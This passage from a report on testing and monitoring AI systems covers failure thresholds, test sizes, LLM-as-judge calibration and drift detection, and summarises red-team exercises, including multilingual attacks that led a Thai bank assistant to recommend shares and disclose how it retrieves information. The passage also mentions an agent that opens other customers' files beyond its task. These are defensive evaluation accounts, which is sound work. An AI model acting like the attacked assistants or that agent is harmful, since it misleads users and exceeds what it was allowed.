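Srivastava's expected-loss formula, which multiplies the probability of failure by the probability that a failure causes harm and by the expected severity of that harm, can also produce a threshold. If the owner can say how much loss is tolerable, rearranging the formula gives the highest acceptable failure rate:

*highest acceptable P(failure) = tolerable loss ÷ [P(harm, given failure) × expected severity]*

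Suppose that wrong answers from a tax helpline cost callers an average of £1 per question, and the owner of a chatbot wants its wrong answers to cost users no more than that. One in five people who receive a wrong answer loses money by acting on it, £500 on average. The chatbot can then give wrong answers to at most 1 ÷ (0.20 × 500) = 0.01, or 1%, of questions. All these figures are invented.

Now the owner adds a safeguard to the online tax form, which warns people when their entries conflict with the rules. Only 4% of wrong answers then lead to a loss. The remaining losses average £625, because the form catches simple mistakes more easily than large, unusual ones. The acceptable failure rate rises to 1 ÷ (0.04 × 625) = 0.04, or 4%, because the chatbot's mistakes now do less damage on average, even though it is no more accurate than before.

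This calculation depends on evidence that the safeguard works. Srivastava gives a hypothetical test in which 12 of 40 failures cause harm without a safeguard and 1 of 80 does with it. The safeguard seems to cut the risk by a factor of 24, but the counts are small. A cautious comparison divides the highest plausible rate with the safeguard by the lowest plausible rate without it, which gives 0.41, a reduction of 59%. If the evidence for the tax form's warning were equally limited, the owner could assume only that the warning cut the probability of harm from 20% to about 8%. The acceptable failure rate would then be about 2% instead of 4%.

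Adding a second safeguard may help less than people expect. Suppose one misses 10% of failures and another misses 20%. The share that gets past both is 2% only if the safeguards fail independently. If they tend to miss the same failures, it could be as high as 10%.

The Home Office relies heavily on human review as a safeguard. A trained user and an investigating officer must look at every possible match and seek other evidence before acting. Yet police inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence, and that some made too few further enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Human review should lower the estimated probability of harm only after someone has measured how many wrong matches reviewers stop.

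### What the formula leaves out

Some harms can't sensibly be priced. When the European Commission assessed the likely impact of the AI Act, it said that it could not put a monetary value on effects on fundamental rights. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, mention a case in which a court did set an amount, awarding €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully sent abroad. They suggest ranking such harms by severity instead of pricing them. A team can then limit the probability of harm at or above a given severity, for instance by requiring that fewer than one conversation in a million exposes somebody's home address.

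Expected loss is also a poor guide to rare disasters. A one-in-ten-million chance of losing £10 million has the same expected loss as the certain loss of £1. Gasiola and colleagues favour a *severity-first* approach, in which the assessor considers how bad the harm could be before how likely it is. They find an example in the AI Act, which bans police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, whatever the probability of harm. Srivastava adds a *stress scenario*, a severe but plausible event such as the failure of a component that many safeguards share. The owner must ask whether the organisation and its users could withstand it, even if nobody can estimate its probability.

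The choice of unit can make a risk look smaller. A 1% chance of harm per conversation means a 63% chance of at least one harm in 100 independent conversations. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing whichever method gives the most convenient answer. A company could even collect very little data, observe no harm and record the probability as zero.

Finally, people can suffer harm even when nothing has failed. A benefits model may correctly flag a form that contains an innocent mistake, and the investigation may leave a family without money for eight weeks. A more accurate model would not prevent this harm. Misuse also needs a separate estimate, because the number of attempts depends on who wants to abuse the system and how hard the safeguards make it to do so.

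### How many tests a threshold needs

Suppose the owner of the tax chatbot sets a maximum failure rate of 1%, and the chatbot answers 100 test questions without a mistake. A chatbot that fails exactly 1% of the time would have a 37% chance of answering all 100 correctly (0.99¹⁰⁰), so the result is weak evidence that the failure rate is within the limit.

For 95% confidence, the test must be hard enough that a chatbot with a 1% failure rate would pass it no more than 5% of the time. If the team allows no failures, it needs the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which is 299. If it allows one failure, it must add the chance of seeing exactly one:

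*0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05*

The smallest *n* is now 473. Stricter limits need far more tests.

| Maximum failure rate | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A good system can easily fail such a test. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would answer all 299 questions correctly only 22% of the time. Even at 0.1%, it would make at least one mistake in about a quarter of such tests. A team that expects its system to be only slightly better than the limit should plan a larger test that allows several failures.

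The team must make that plan in advance. Suppose it runs 299 tests, sees one failure and then decides to continue to 473. A chatbot with a 1% failure rate then has two chances to pass, and its overall probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

When an unsafe release would be very harmful, the team needs more than 95% confidence. Kaur considers an owner who initially thinks the failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, and who judges an unsafe release to be 100 times as bad as a needless delay. Kaur calculates that this owner needs 915 tests without a failure before releasing the system.

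All these numbers depend on the assumption that the tests resemble real use, which is the most important assumption and the hardest to check. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real questions to chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. The comparison did not cover real attacks, which sets of this kind may still resemble. But without some reason to think test questions represent real ones, a clean result sets no limit on the failure rate in use. If staff write 299 tidy questions about income tax, a perfect score is little evidence of how the system will handle a worried user who types half a sentence about a house.

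The tests must also be independent. Ten versions of the same question are not ten separate pieces of evidence, because a chatbot that gets one right will probably get the others right too. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions of each question and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten versions of each question and a correlation of 0.1, 299 tests count as about 157 independent ones, and the team would need roughly 570 to match 299 independent tests. The scoring must be reliable as well. If assessors overlook one failure in five, 299 tests with no recorded failures support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1.25% instead of 1%.

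Random testing is impractical for very rare failures. Showing by testing alone that an aircraft meets the one-in-a-billion limit would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) proposes a more efficient method for language models. Testers use a small number of trial runs to find the kinds of input on which a model tends to fail. They then test those inputs more often than random sampling would, and correct the result for the difference. The experiments used templates for school mathematics problems, where testers know the range of possible questions, but nobody has a similar list of everything people might ask about tax.

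### Why subgroups need so much data

Comparing groups takes more data than checking a single limit. Imagine a tool that screens patients for a disease. Its *miss rate*, the share of people with the disease whom it fails to flag, is 10% in one group and 15% in another. *Power* is the probability that a study will detect a real difference of a given size. For 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, the number of true cases needed in each group is:

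*(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680*

Only people who have the disease count towards the miss rate. If 7% of patients have it, the study needs roughly 9,700 people in each group, and somebody must determine, without using the tool, which of them have the disease. Again, these figures hold only if the cases are independent and represent the patients the tool will be used on.

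With 100 true cases in each group, a study would miss this difference about four times in five. A finding of no significant difference between groups is therefore poor evidence of fairness unless the study was large enough to detect one. Smaller gaps require larger samples. Distinguishing 12.5% from 10% would take about 2,500 true cases per group, and Kaur finds that distinguishing harm rates of 1% and 0.5% in two versions of a language model takes 4,670 prompts per version. But a gap as wide as the one between Black and white people in the police test would probably show up in a few hundred searches.

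### What a small organisation can do

Partnership on AI and Resaro warn that large organisations can afford thorough evaluations but smaller ones usually cannot. A clinic with a few thousand patients will never collect 680 cases of a fairly uncommon disease in every group. It has several options, though none fully replaces the missing evidence.

Clinics can pool their results if they use the same version of the tool in much the same way and define a miss identically. Ten clinics with 70 true cases each in a given group would then have enough between them. They should still check each clinic's results separately, because pooling can hide a failure at one clinic, such as one with older scanners. Clinics can also assemble past cases from medical records, which avoids screening thousands of healthy people. But records contain only the cases that doctors found, so those hardest to detect may be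 missing, and clinics can't use a sample of only ill people to measure how often the tool raises false alarms.

It may be enough for the clinic to check whether the miss rate in each group is below a fixed maximum, which is less demanding than testing whether two groups differ by five percentage points. Twenty-nine cases without a miss would support a maximum of 10%. This is a much weaker claim than one about the difference between groups, and the clinic should say so.

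If the evidence remains thin, the clinic can limit what the tool may do. It could let the tool move urgent patients up the queue while a doctor still reads every scan. It could also exclude groups for whom it has almost no data. Srivastava points out that running a pilot on 5% of cases reduces the number of people at risk without reducing the danger to each of them. A pilot therefore also needs a safeguard that stops a failure from reaching the patient.

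### Who may accept the remaining risk

A team that has spent a year on a system will find reasons to accept 88% when the threshold was 90%. Fixing the threshold before anyone sees the results makes that harder. Kaur recommends recording the types of harm, the failure rate the test should detect, the method for choosing test cases and the rule for the final decision. Under Srivastava's rules, a claim is supported only if the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is at or below the limit. If there were no failures but the test was too small, the claim stays unresolved, and the owner may not treat the system as safe.

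A threshold may turn out to be badly chosen, so exceptions should still be possible. The person who can grant one should be named in advance and should not be responsible for building the system, testing it or meeting its business targets. Srivastava requires a written reason and an expiry date for every exception, and does not allow an exception to turn a failed claim into a supported one. If the owner changes the threshold itself, the team should test the system against the new value with fresh data.

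The police case shows what can happen without this separation. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of the algorithm's bias in September 2024. The chiefs raised the similarity score that a photograph needs before the software proposes it, which greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month.

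The complaint had some merit, because a missed suspect may go on to hurt somebody. But the fall from 56% to 14% includes both false and correct matches, so it does not show how many real suspects the police would have missed. A rule written before the test could have set a maximum false match rate for every group and a minimum share of real suspects that the search must find. If no setting met both limits, the chiefs would have had to stop the searches or justify an exception.

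The police chiefs who restored the old setting also led the forces that wanted it. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias more than a year after the chiefs did, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government says it intends to create an independent body with powers to monitor the police and enforce standards. If that body can also set the maximum false match rate, police chiefs will no longer be able to waive it for themselves.

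## Testing the whole system before release

A threshold means little unless the test behind it resembles real use. So before release, a team has to run the complete system, including its search step and safeguards, on the kinds of questions people will ask.

### Why benchmark scores predict so little

A public benchmark tests every model on the same fixed questions under controlled conditions. That helps a team choose a model, but real use is less controlled. Partnership on AI and Resaro give the example of a medical transcription tool that does well on a benchmark of studio-quality recordings. In a clinic, it has to handle accents, background noise and interrupted sentences that the benchmark didn't include. *AI Assurance* adds that the top model on a coding benchmark may still repeatedly break a financial firm's own formatting rules.

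Products built for one profession can also differ widely. In 2024, researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI tested commercial legal research tools on more than 200 questions chosen in advance. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave incorrect information more than 17% of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research more than 34% of the time. Those figures are too old to describe today's products, but a lawyer choosing between the tools at the time needed them and could not have got them from scores for the underlying models.

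### What Singapore's pilot tested

Singapore has published an unusually detailed record of how organisations test complete systems. In February 2025 the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the pilot matched 17 deployers of generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The 17 applications came from 10 industries, including banking and healthcare, and 12 had a human in the loop. Only five served customers or the public, so the pilot provides less evidence about a service like GOV.UK Chat than about tools for staff.

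The AI Verify Foundation set five ground rules. Each application had to use at least one large language model or a multimodal model, which also handles material such as images or sound. It had to be in use already or intended for use, which ruled out experimental applications. The exercise had to consist of technical tests, not a review of procedures, and the tests had to cover the application as well as the model inside it. The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application.

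Deployers chose which risks to test. They cared most about accuracy and robustness, compliance with the regulations for their use, and content safety. Accuracy ranked high partly because 15 of the applications summarised documents and 13 retrieved passages to answer from, according to the AI Verify Foundation (2025). Unfair bias was among the five risks tested most often, but not among the top three concerns. The ranking reflects the deployers' concerns, which may not be the risks that would most harm the people affected. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS, whom the AI Verify Foundation quotes, called running tests and computing numbers "the easy part" and said the hard part was knowing which tests to run and how to interpret them.

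Testers rarely used ready-made test sets, except to check content safety in applications for outside users. Ready-made sets make sense there because a racist reply is unacceptable almost anywhere, whereas the right summary of a hospital report depends on the hospital. The firm AIDX, which tested a health assistant for Singapore's public healthcare system, found fixed test sets inadequate for a setting so specific and changeable, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025).

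The pilot ended with four recommendations:

1. Work out which risks matter in the application's own setting, and design tests for those.
2. Expect to create test data, using both people and AI, because nobody has the right dataset to hand.
3. Test the steps inside the application as well as its final output.
4. Use language models as judges, but design them carefully and calibrate them against people.

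These recommendations came from the participants' experience. The pilot did not compare systems tested this way with systems tested differently, so it can't show how much harm the recommendations prevent.

A permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, followed in 2025. The AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) reports that the two exercises had covered 30 applications by May 2026, 13 of them in the latest group. Participants must publish their methods and the effort involved, but the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) keeps test results confidential to the deployer and the tester. The case studies are therefore much better evidence of how to run a test than of how well the systems performed.

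### Building realistic cases

Testers can't always draw test cases from records of real use. A new system has none, and privacy may prevent a team from giving existing records to an outside tester. AIDX faced this problem when it tested a feature of the job site JobStreet that tells people how well they fit an advertised job and how to stand out. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Job Matching with Personalised Insights*, AIDX used a language model to invent candidates in office administration, IT and hospitality, and checked by hand that they were realistic. JobStreet's parent company, SEEK, then paired the candidates with real advertisements.

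To look for invented facts, AIDX started with 100 candidates and wrote 900 reworded profiles with the same qualifications. It split each reply into claims about the candidate and checked them against the profile. It also compared the replies across different wordings of the same candidate's profile, since a change in the advice would mean the system was reacting to phrasing.

The test for bias used about 5,000 profiles. AIDX copied a candidate's profile and changed only one characteristic, such as race, gender or the prestige of a former employer. If the system assessed the two profiles differently, that would suggest the characteristic had influenced it. This method can detect bias without data about real applicants, but only for characteristics that testers think to vary. AIDX did not vary age, marital status or disability. Invented profiles may also be neater than those real applicants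 write.

The work took AIDX 40 working days and SEEK four. Preparing the test datasets took 15 of AIDX's days, and inventing the candidates took three.

### Adding unusual and hostile cases

Ordinary test cases seldom show how a system responds when somebody types in an unexpected way or tries to make it misbehave. In a 2026 sandbox case, the firm Vulcan tested Jingjai, an assistant that answers questions about insurance and benefits for staff at the technology arm of the Thai bank KASIKORNBANK. The AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai* describes how Vulcan combined 11 threats, such as leaking system information, with 29 attack techniques and four ways of writing: Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai in Roman letters. This produced 1,276 test cases. Vulcan repeated identical attacks in separate sessions, because an attack that fails once may succeed the next time.

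Attacks in Thai succeeded slightly more often than attacks in English, though Vulcan cautions that its sample was limited. One request in Thai was for a fortune-cookie message that included the best shares to buy. The assistant, Jingjai, is not supposed to give recommendations, but it named specific shares.

Attacks in Romanised Thai succeeded less often, but Vulcan found that the assistant often hadn't understood them. One such prompt still led the assistant to start describing how it retrieves information. A team that counted only successful attacks would have mistaken the lower rate for good security. Testers need to ask the system harmless questions in each style of writing first, and treat a low attack success rate as a sign of safety only where the system answers those questions properly.

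The assistant handled widely known sensitive subjects well, such as the border dispute with Cambodia, but showed bias against people from rural Thailand. An international test set would probably not have covered either subject.

Asenion, another testing firm, used a stricter rule for SAVOS, a hiring tool that interviews candidates by chat with no human involved. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally*, Asenion rated a type of risk as high after one successful attack and stopped testing it. If no attack succeeded, Asenion continued until it had 95% confidence that the failure rate was at most 1%. By the arithmetic already given for the tax chatbot, that takes 299 tests with no failures, but the case study does not give the number Asenion ran.

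Stopping at the first successful attack saves money if one success is enough to block release. But the tester never learns whether attacks succeed once in ten attempts or once in 500, and so has no baseline for measuring a partial repair. The 1% limit also applies only to attacks like the ones Asenion tried.

Repairs can cause new faults, so testers have to rerun the full set of cases before release. Knovel Engineering found this with a voicebot that plays a patient for medical students in Singapore, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)*. Knovel's testers asked 29 clinical questions in warm, neutral and curt voices, then repeated them in Chinese. The voicebot reacted no differently to a curt student than to a warm one, a weakness in a tool meant to teach empathy. After the developers made changes, the voicebot resisted manipulation better but became less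 stable when handling two languages, which a retest of only the manipulation attempts would not have shown.

### Checking the steps inside the system

Resaro tested a legal research tool that searches case law and legislation, then uses a language model to write an answer from the results. The answers were faithful to those sources, but Partnership on AI and Resaro report that the search frequently missed the most relevant material in the tool's own library. A lawyer could have found every citation accurate and still relied on an incomplete account of the law. Because Resaro had scored the search separately, the engineers knew which part to repair.

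Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* describes what appears to be the same test, on LawNet AI, a product of the Singapore Academy of Law. It adds that a newer decision can supersede an older case, and that a small change in a legal question can change the correct answer. A reference answer written for a vague question may therefore be wrong, and the tool will lose marks for disagreeing with it. Both accounts come from Resaro, which sells this testing service. Neither gives a score or the number of questions, so an outsider can't judge how bad the search was or whether the repair worked.

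A team can look for the same fault in GOV.UK Chat. For the question about the gifted house, an expert might list three passages of guidance that a good answer needs. If the search finds only one, it scores 33% on that question. The testers then give the model all three passages. If the model now answers correctly, the search probably caused the error. If the answer still leaves out the tax on the gain, the model or its instructions also need work.

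Such checks are possible only if the system lets testers see its intermediate results. SoftServe had this problem when it tested a tool that summarises medical reports at Changi General Hospital, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025). SoftServe also found that source citations for individual facts made human review easier. SAVOS had no testing interface, and testers could reach its main feature only through an ordinary login, so its developer and Asenion had to write extra software. The whole exercise took the developer about 100 hours of work and Asenion about 120.

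AI agents take actions as well as write answers, so the intermediate steps can matter more than the result. An agent asked to correct a customer's address might open a hundred other customers' files first, and the final record would still look correct. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' account of an international testing exercise, gives this as a reason to examine how an agent reached its result.

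### Calibrating an automated judge

Testers then have to score thousands of replies. Ordinary software can check simple properties, such as whether a reply contains a postcode. For questions of meaning, the pilot's testers relied mainly on human reviewers and automated judges. Automated judges make mistakes, so the share of replies they flag can differ from the share that are bad.

Calibration measures those mistakes. People rate a sample of the replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the team compares the two sets of ratings. Besides the judge's sensitivity, here the share of bad replies that it flags, the team needs its *specificity*, the share of acceptable replies that it passes. The flags include both bad replies that the judge catches and acceptable ones that it flags by mistake:

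*flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)*

Rearranging this gives an estimate of the true rate:

*true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of replies. The estimated true rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.85, or about 8.2%. In 1,000 replies, the counts would be roughly as follows.

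| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad replies | 74 | 8 | 82 |
| Acceptable replies | 46 | 872 | 918 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

If the owner had set a limit of 10%, the system would fail on the judge's raw figure and pass on the corrected one. More than a third of the flags are wrong, even though the judge is fairly good, because it has many more acceptable replies to misjudge than unacceptable ones.

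The corrected figure is only as reliable as the calibration. If people rated just 100 acceptable replies and the judge passed 95 of them, its true specificity could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. Even if the team knew the sensitivity exactly, the corrected rate could then be from about 1% to 11%, so the owner could not tell whether the system met the 10% limit. With 1,000 acceptable replies, the range would shrink to about 6.5% to 9.5%. The sample must also include replies that the judge passed, because reviewers who read only the flagged ones will never find the bad replies it missed.

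*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that weak judges make the correction unstable, because the formula divides by a small number. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.55, that number is 0.15, so a change of one percentage point in the flagged rate moves the corrected rate by almost seven points. The same change moves the better judge's corrected rate by only 1.2 points. Results from a judge that does no better than guessing can't be corrected.

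*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured the error rates of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as a judge of whether pairs of comments by different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. In a test on 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871), missing about one in eight, and correctly rejected 91 of the 94 others (a specificity of 0.968).

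Those are good results, but errors at these rates would still distort the measurement of something rare. If a judge with these error rates flagged 5% of a chatbot's replies, the corrected rate would be about 2%, and most of the flags would be false alarms. The researchers applied their correction to 65,704 pairs, which assumes that the error rates from the 164 hold for the rest.

The same assumption becomes riskier when a team uses one calibration for several models. If a new model writes wrong answers more fluently, the judge may miss more of them, and the old correction will then make the new model look better than it is. A judge calibrated on English replies may also do worse on replies in Romanised Thai.

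Another method, PPI++, avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. It starts with the rate of bad replies that people found in their sample and adjusts it using the judge:

*estimated rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the full test − judge's rate in the sample)*

Suppose people find 8% of the sample bad, while the judge flags 13% of the sample and 12% of the full test. The sample was probably a little worse than the full test, so the estimate should be below 8%. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. If λ is 0.8, the estimate is 8% − 0.8 × 1%, or 7.2%. With a useless judge, λ would be close to zero, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the human ratings. This makes PPI++ the safer choice when a team doubts its judge, but it requires people to rate a fresh, representative sample for each system.

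Checks on the judges in the sandbox were less formal. Asenion's staff could overrule the judge on SAVOS, and AIDX reviewed samples of its judge's verdicts by hand to catch faulty instructions before they affected thousands of results. Neither case study gives its judge's sensitivity or specificity.

### Reporting the results to the person who decides

The interior ministry of the German state of Baden-Württemberg used to publish its crime statistics as a PDF of several hundred pages. In 2026, weeks before a state election, it built a chatbot to answer citizens' questions about them. A wrong figure could have misled voters and embarrassed the government, so the ministry hired Resaro to test the chatbot before releasing it.

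Partnership on AI and Resaro describe a chatbot test with twelve indicators. These included factual accuracy, bias, efficiency, and how the chatbot handled spelling mistakes, repeated questions and questions outside its subject. The test also covered resistance to *prompt injection*, in which a user enters text meant to override the system's instructions. Resaro graded the chatbot from A to E on each indicator, using its ASQI method.

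The minister received a recommendation on whether to release the chatbot, with the twelve grades at its core. Ministry staff could also open the results of individual prompts to see where the chatbot failed and decide whether each failure mattered. This division is sensible because a minister can't read every prompt, and a B for accuracy doesn't show whether the chatbot misspelled words or gave the wrong number of murders.

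The minister approved the release. Resaro thinks the results gave the minister a solid basis for the decision, but its account omits the full set of grades, the number of prompts and any minimum grade set beforehand. Even with the grades, outsiders would struggle to compare the chatbot with one that another firm tested. This is why participants in Singapore's pilot wanted common ways to assess accuracy and safety, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*. Resaro also says the chatbot has performed as expected since its release, but publishes no measurements from real use.

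## Monitoring the system in use

A test before release measures one version of a system on the cases its testers chose. After release, people ask different questions, the rules that determine the right answers change, and the software that supplies the system's input breaks or gets replaced. Monitoring lets the owner detect these changes.

### What a team can watch

A team can watch five kinds of signal, which arrive at very different speeds.

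| Signal | When it arrives | What a change can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as the topics of questions or the share of blank fields | At once | New kinds of user, or a broken data feed | Whether the answers got worse |
| Outputs, such as the share of applications flagged | At once | A shift in how the system behaves | Whether the new behaviour is right |
| Human overrides, such as a doctor rejecting a result | Minutes to days | Staff gaining or losing trust in the system | Errors that staff don't notice either |
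| Errors, found by comparing outputs with correct answers | When somebody supplies the correct answer | A fall in accuracy | Errors in cases nobody checks |
| Outcomes, such as tax penalties or deaths | Days to years | Harm or benefit to people | Whether the system caused it |

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, compared several of these signals on four clinical AI systems that one large healthcare organisation had used for 18 to 24 months without changing the models. The first system estimated the risk that a hospital patient would need intensive care within 24 hours. Its *AUROC* is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who goes on to need intensive care than to one who doesn't. The AUROC barely changed in the first six months, falling from 0.82 to 0.81.

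The system's *calibration* had already worsened by then. A system is well calibrated if about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the outcome, and likewise for other risks. The calibration slope, which should be 1, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and later to 0.71, so the estimates had become too extreme. The system still ranked patients roughly correctly by risk, but a ward that acted on every risk above 20% would have acted on the wrong number of patients.

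Loss of calibration was associated much more strongly with missing inputs and late data than with changes in the mix of patients, and it had almost no relation to how often staff acknowledged or overrode alerts. These associations come from a single organisation, and an imaging system in the same study lost more of its ability to rank patients. Still, counting blank fields takes almost no effort and is possible as soon as the system is running, so it is a sensible place to start.

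### Changed inputs and changed answers

The two main kinds of drift are *covariate shift*, a change in the input data, and *concept drift*, a change in the relation between inputs and outputs (Leung, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026, *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models*). In GOV.UK Chat, a surge in questions about tax returns each January would be covariate shift. If a Budget changed the tax rules, that would cause concept drift, because the same question would then have a different right answer.

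Concept drift occurred in medicine in 2016, when international guidelines redefined sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes how models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one. Monitoring only the models' inputs would not have detected the change, because the patients were the same as before.

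Inputs can also change without harming a model's performance. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. They tested it on later records, half a year at a time, and its performance fell little or not at all. When they instead trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data with a growing share of patients from other age groups, performance dropped clearly.

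Harm without drift is easier to overlook. If GOV.UK Chat has given the wrong answer about the gifted house since it opened, every chart of its behaviour will show no change. Monitoring for change only shows whether a system still performs as it did at the start.

Not every model degrades over time. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that the 91% degradation rate people sometimes cite comes from 128 combinations of models and datasets in several fields. It is not an estimate of how many deployed tools will get worse.

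### Measuring a change in inputs

The *population stability index* is a common measure of how far a distribution has moved. The team divides cases into groups, compares each group's current share with its share in a reference period, and adds up the results:

*index = sum of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)*

If half of the questions in the reference period concerned tax and 60% do now, the index is 0.10 × ln(1.2) + (−0.10) × ln(0.8), or about 0.04. A common industry threshold for an alarm is 0.2, which the index would reach here only if the split were about 72 to 28.

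The index gives little weight to small groups, however serious their questions are. If questions about domestic abuse rose from 0.1% to 0.5% of the total, five times as many people would be asking for urgent help, but the index would be only about 0.006. A team should therefore count its most sensitive topics separately.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

When a team can measure errors directly, a *control chart* helps it tell a real change from ordinary variation. Suppose a chatbot normally gets 5% of answers wrong and reviewers check a random 400 each week. The weekly figure will vary by chance, with a standard deviation (sigma) of √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400), or about 1.1 percentage points. The usual limits are three standard deviations either side of the normal rate, a formula that University of Minnesota Morris' *7.4.1 P Chart* sets out:

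*upper limit = 0.05 + 3 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.083*

The team investigates when the error rate goes above 8.3%, which means at least 34 errors in a week. The chart detects only changes from the 5% rate, so 5% must itself be acceptable.

This chart is slow to find small, lasting changes because it judges each week alone. A *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, carries evidence forward. Each week the team works out how many standard deviations the error rate is above normal, subtracts an allowance of 0.5 and adds the result to a running total, which can't go below zero:

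*new total = max(0, old total + deviation − 0.5)*

The alarm sounds when the total passes 5. In this invented example, the error rate has risen to about 6.5%.

| Week | Errors in 400 answers | Error rate | Deviation | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 6.00% | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 27 | 6.75% | 1.61 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 25 | 6.25% | 1.15 | 2.17 |
| 4 | 28 | 7.00% | 1.84 | 3.51 |
| 5 | 26 | 6.50% | 1.38 | 4.38 |
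| 6 | 27 | 6.75% | 1.61 | 5.49 |

No week comes near 8.3%, so the ordinary chart stays silent, but the running total passes 5 in week six.

The textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average figures for normally distributed measurements. For a lasting shift of one standard deviation, the ordinary chart takes about 44 points to raise an alarm and the CUSUM about 10. The CUSUM also raises fewer false alarms, one per 465 points compared with one per 370. But it takes slightly longer to detect a sudden shift of three standard deviations, 2.6 points compared with 2.0. According to the chapter, people often run both charts together for this reason.

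### False alarms

At a rate of one false alarm per 370 checks, a team that checks 200 independent indicators every day should expect 200 ÷ 370, or 0.54, false alarms a day, which is about one every two days. If a real fault occurs once every three months, staff will investigate nearly 50 false alarms for each real fault, and they may well stop responding to alarms.

Wider limits reduce false alarms but delay detection. To get only one false alarm a month from the same 200 indicators, the team would need limits of about 3.8 standard deviations. They would then notice a shift of three standard deviations after four or five days on average, instead of two. Dropping indicators that nobody would act on also reduces false alarms, without delaying detection in the remaining ones.

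Indicators are rarely independent in practice. If one data feed fails, 40 charts may trigger alarms at once, so the software should group alarms that share a likely cause. A team can also require a second bad reading before alerting anyone, except where one bad reading could mean serious harm.

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) counted false alarms from five drift detectors on US census data. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring and drew every day's records from the reference data, so any alarm was false. With 50 records a day, the stability index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 records, it did so on about 12 days, and with 200, on fewer than two.

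Sampling noise explains most of this. Singh divided each characteristic into ten groups. With 50 records, random variation alone then gives an average index of about 9 ÷ 50, or 0.18, and at least one of 14 characteristics will almost certainly exceed 0.2. A small clinic that copies the industry threshold could therefore get an alarm every day.

A drift detector that raises few false alarms may also miss real drift. In Singh's test, maximum mean discrepancy rarely raised a false alarm but missed nearly all the drift that Singh planted in people's ages. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, did best. It raised false alarms on an average of fewer than 0.5 days in 30 and caught the planted drift on up to 90% of days. Singh also reports that a stricter threshold, adjusted for the number of tests, cut false alarms substantially, but the published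 counts are identical with and without the adjustment.

### Deciding who responds

Teams should rank alarms by what could happen to people, because the size of a statistical shift is a poor guide to its importance. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends a warning threshold that starts an investigation and a separate stop threshold that can suspend the tool when safety is at risk. It treats retraining as an option only after someone has found the cause, since a model retrained on data from a broken feed could learn the fault.

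Each alarm also needs a named owner. Levy and Berger found that nobody at the aerospace company knew who would receive an alert. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* also calls for ownership and "stop rules". The following scheme for GOV.UK Chat is invented.

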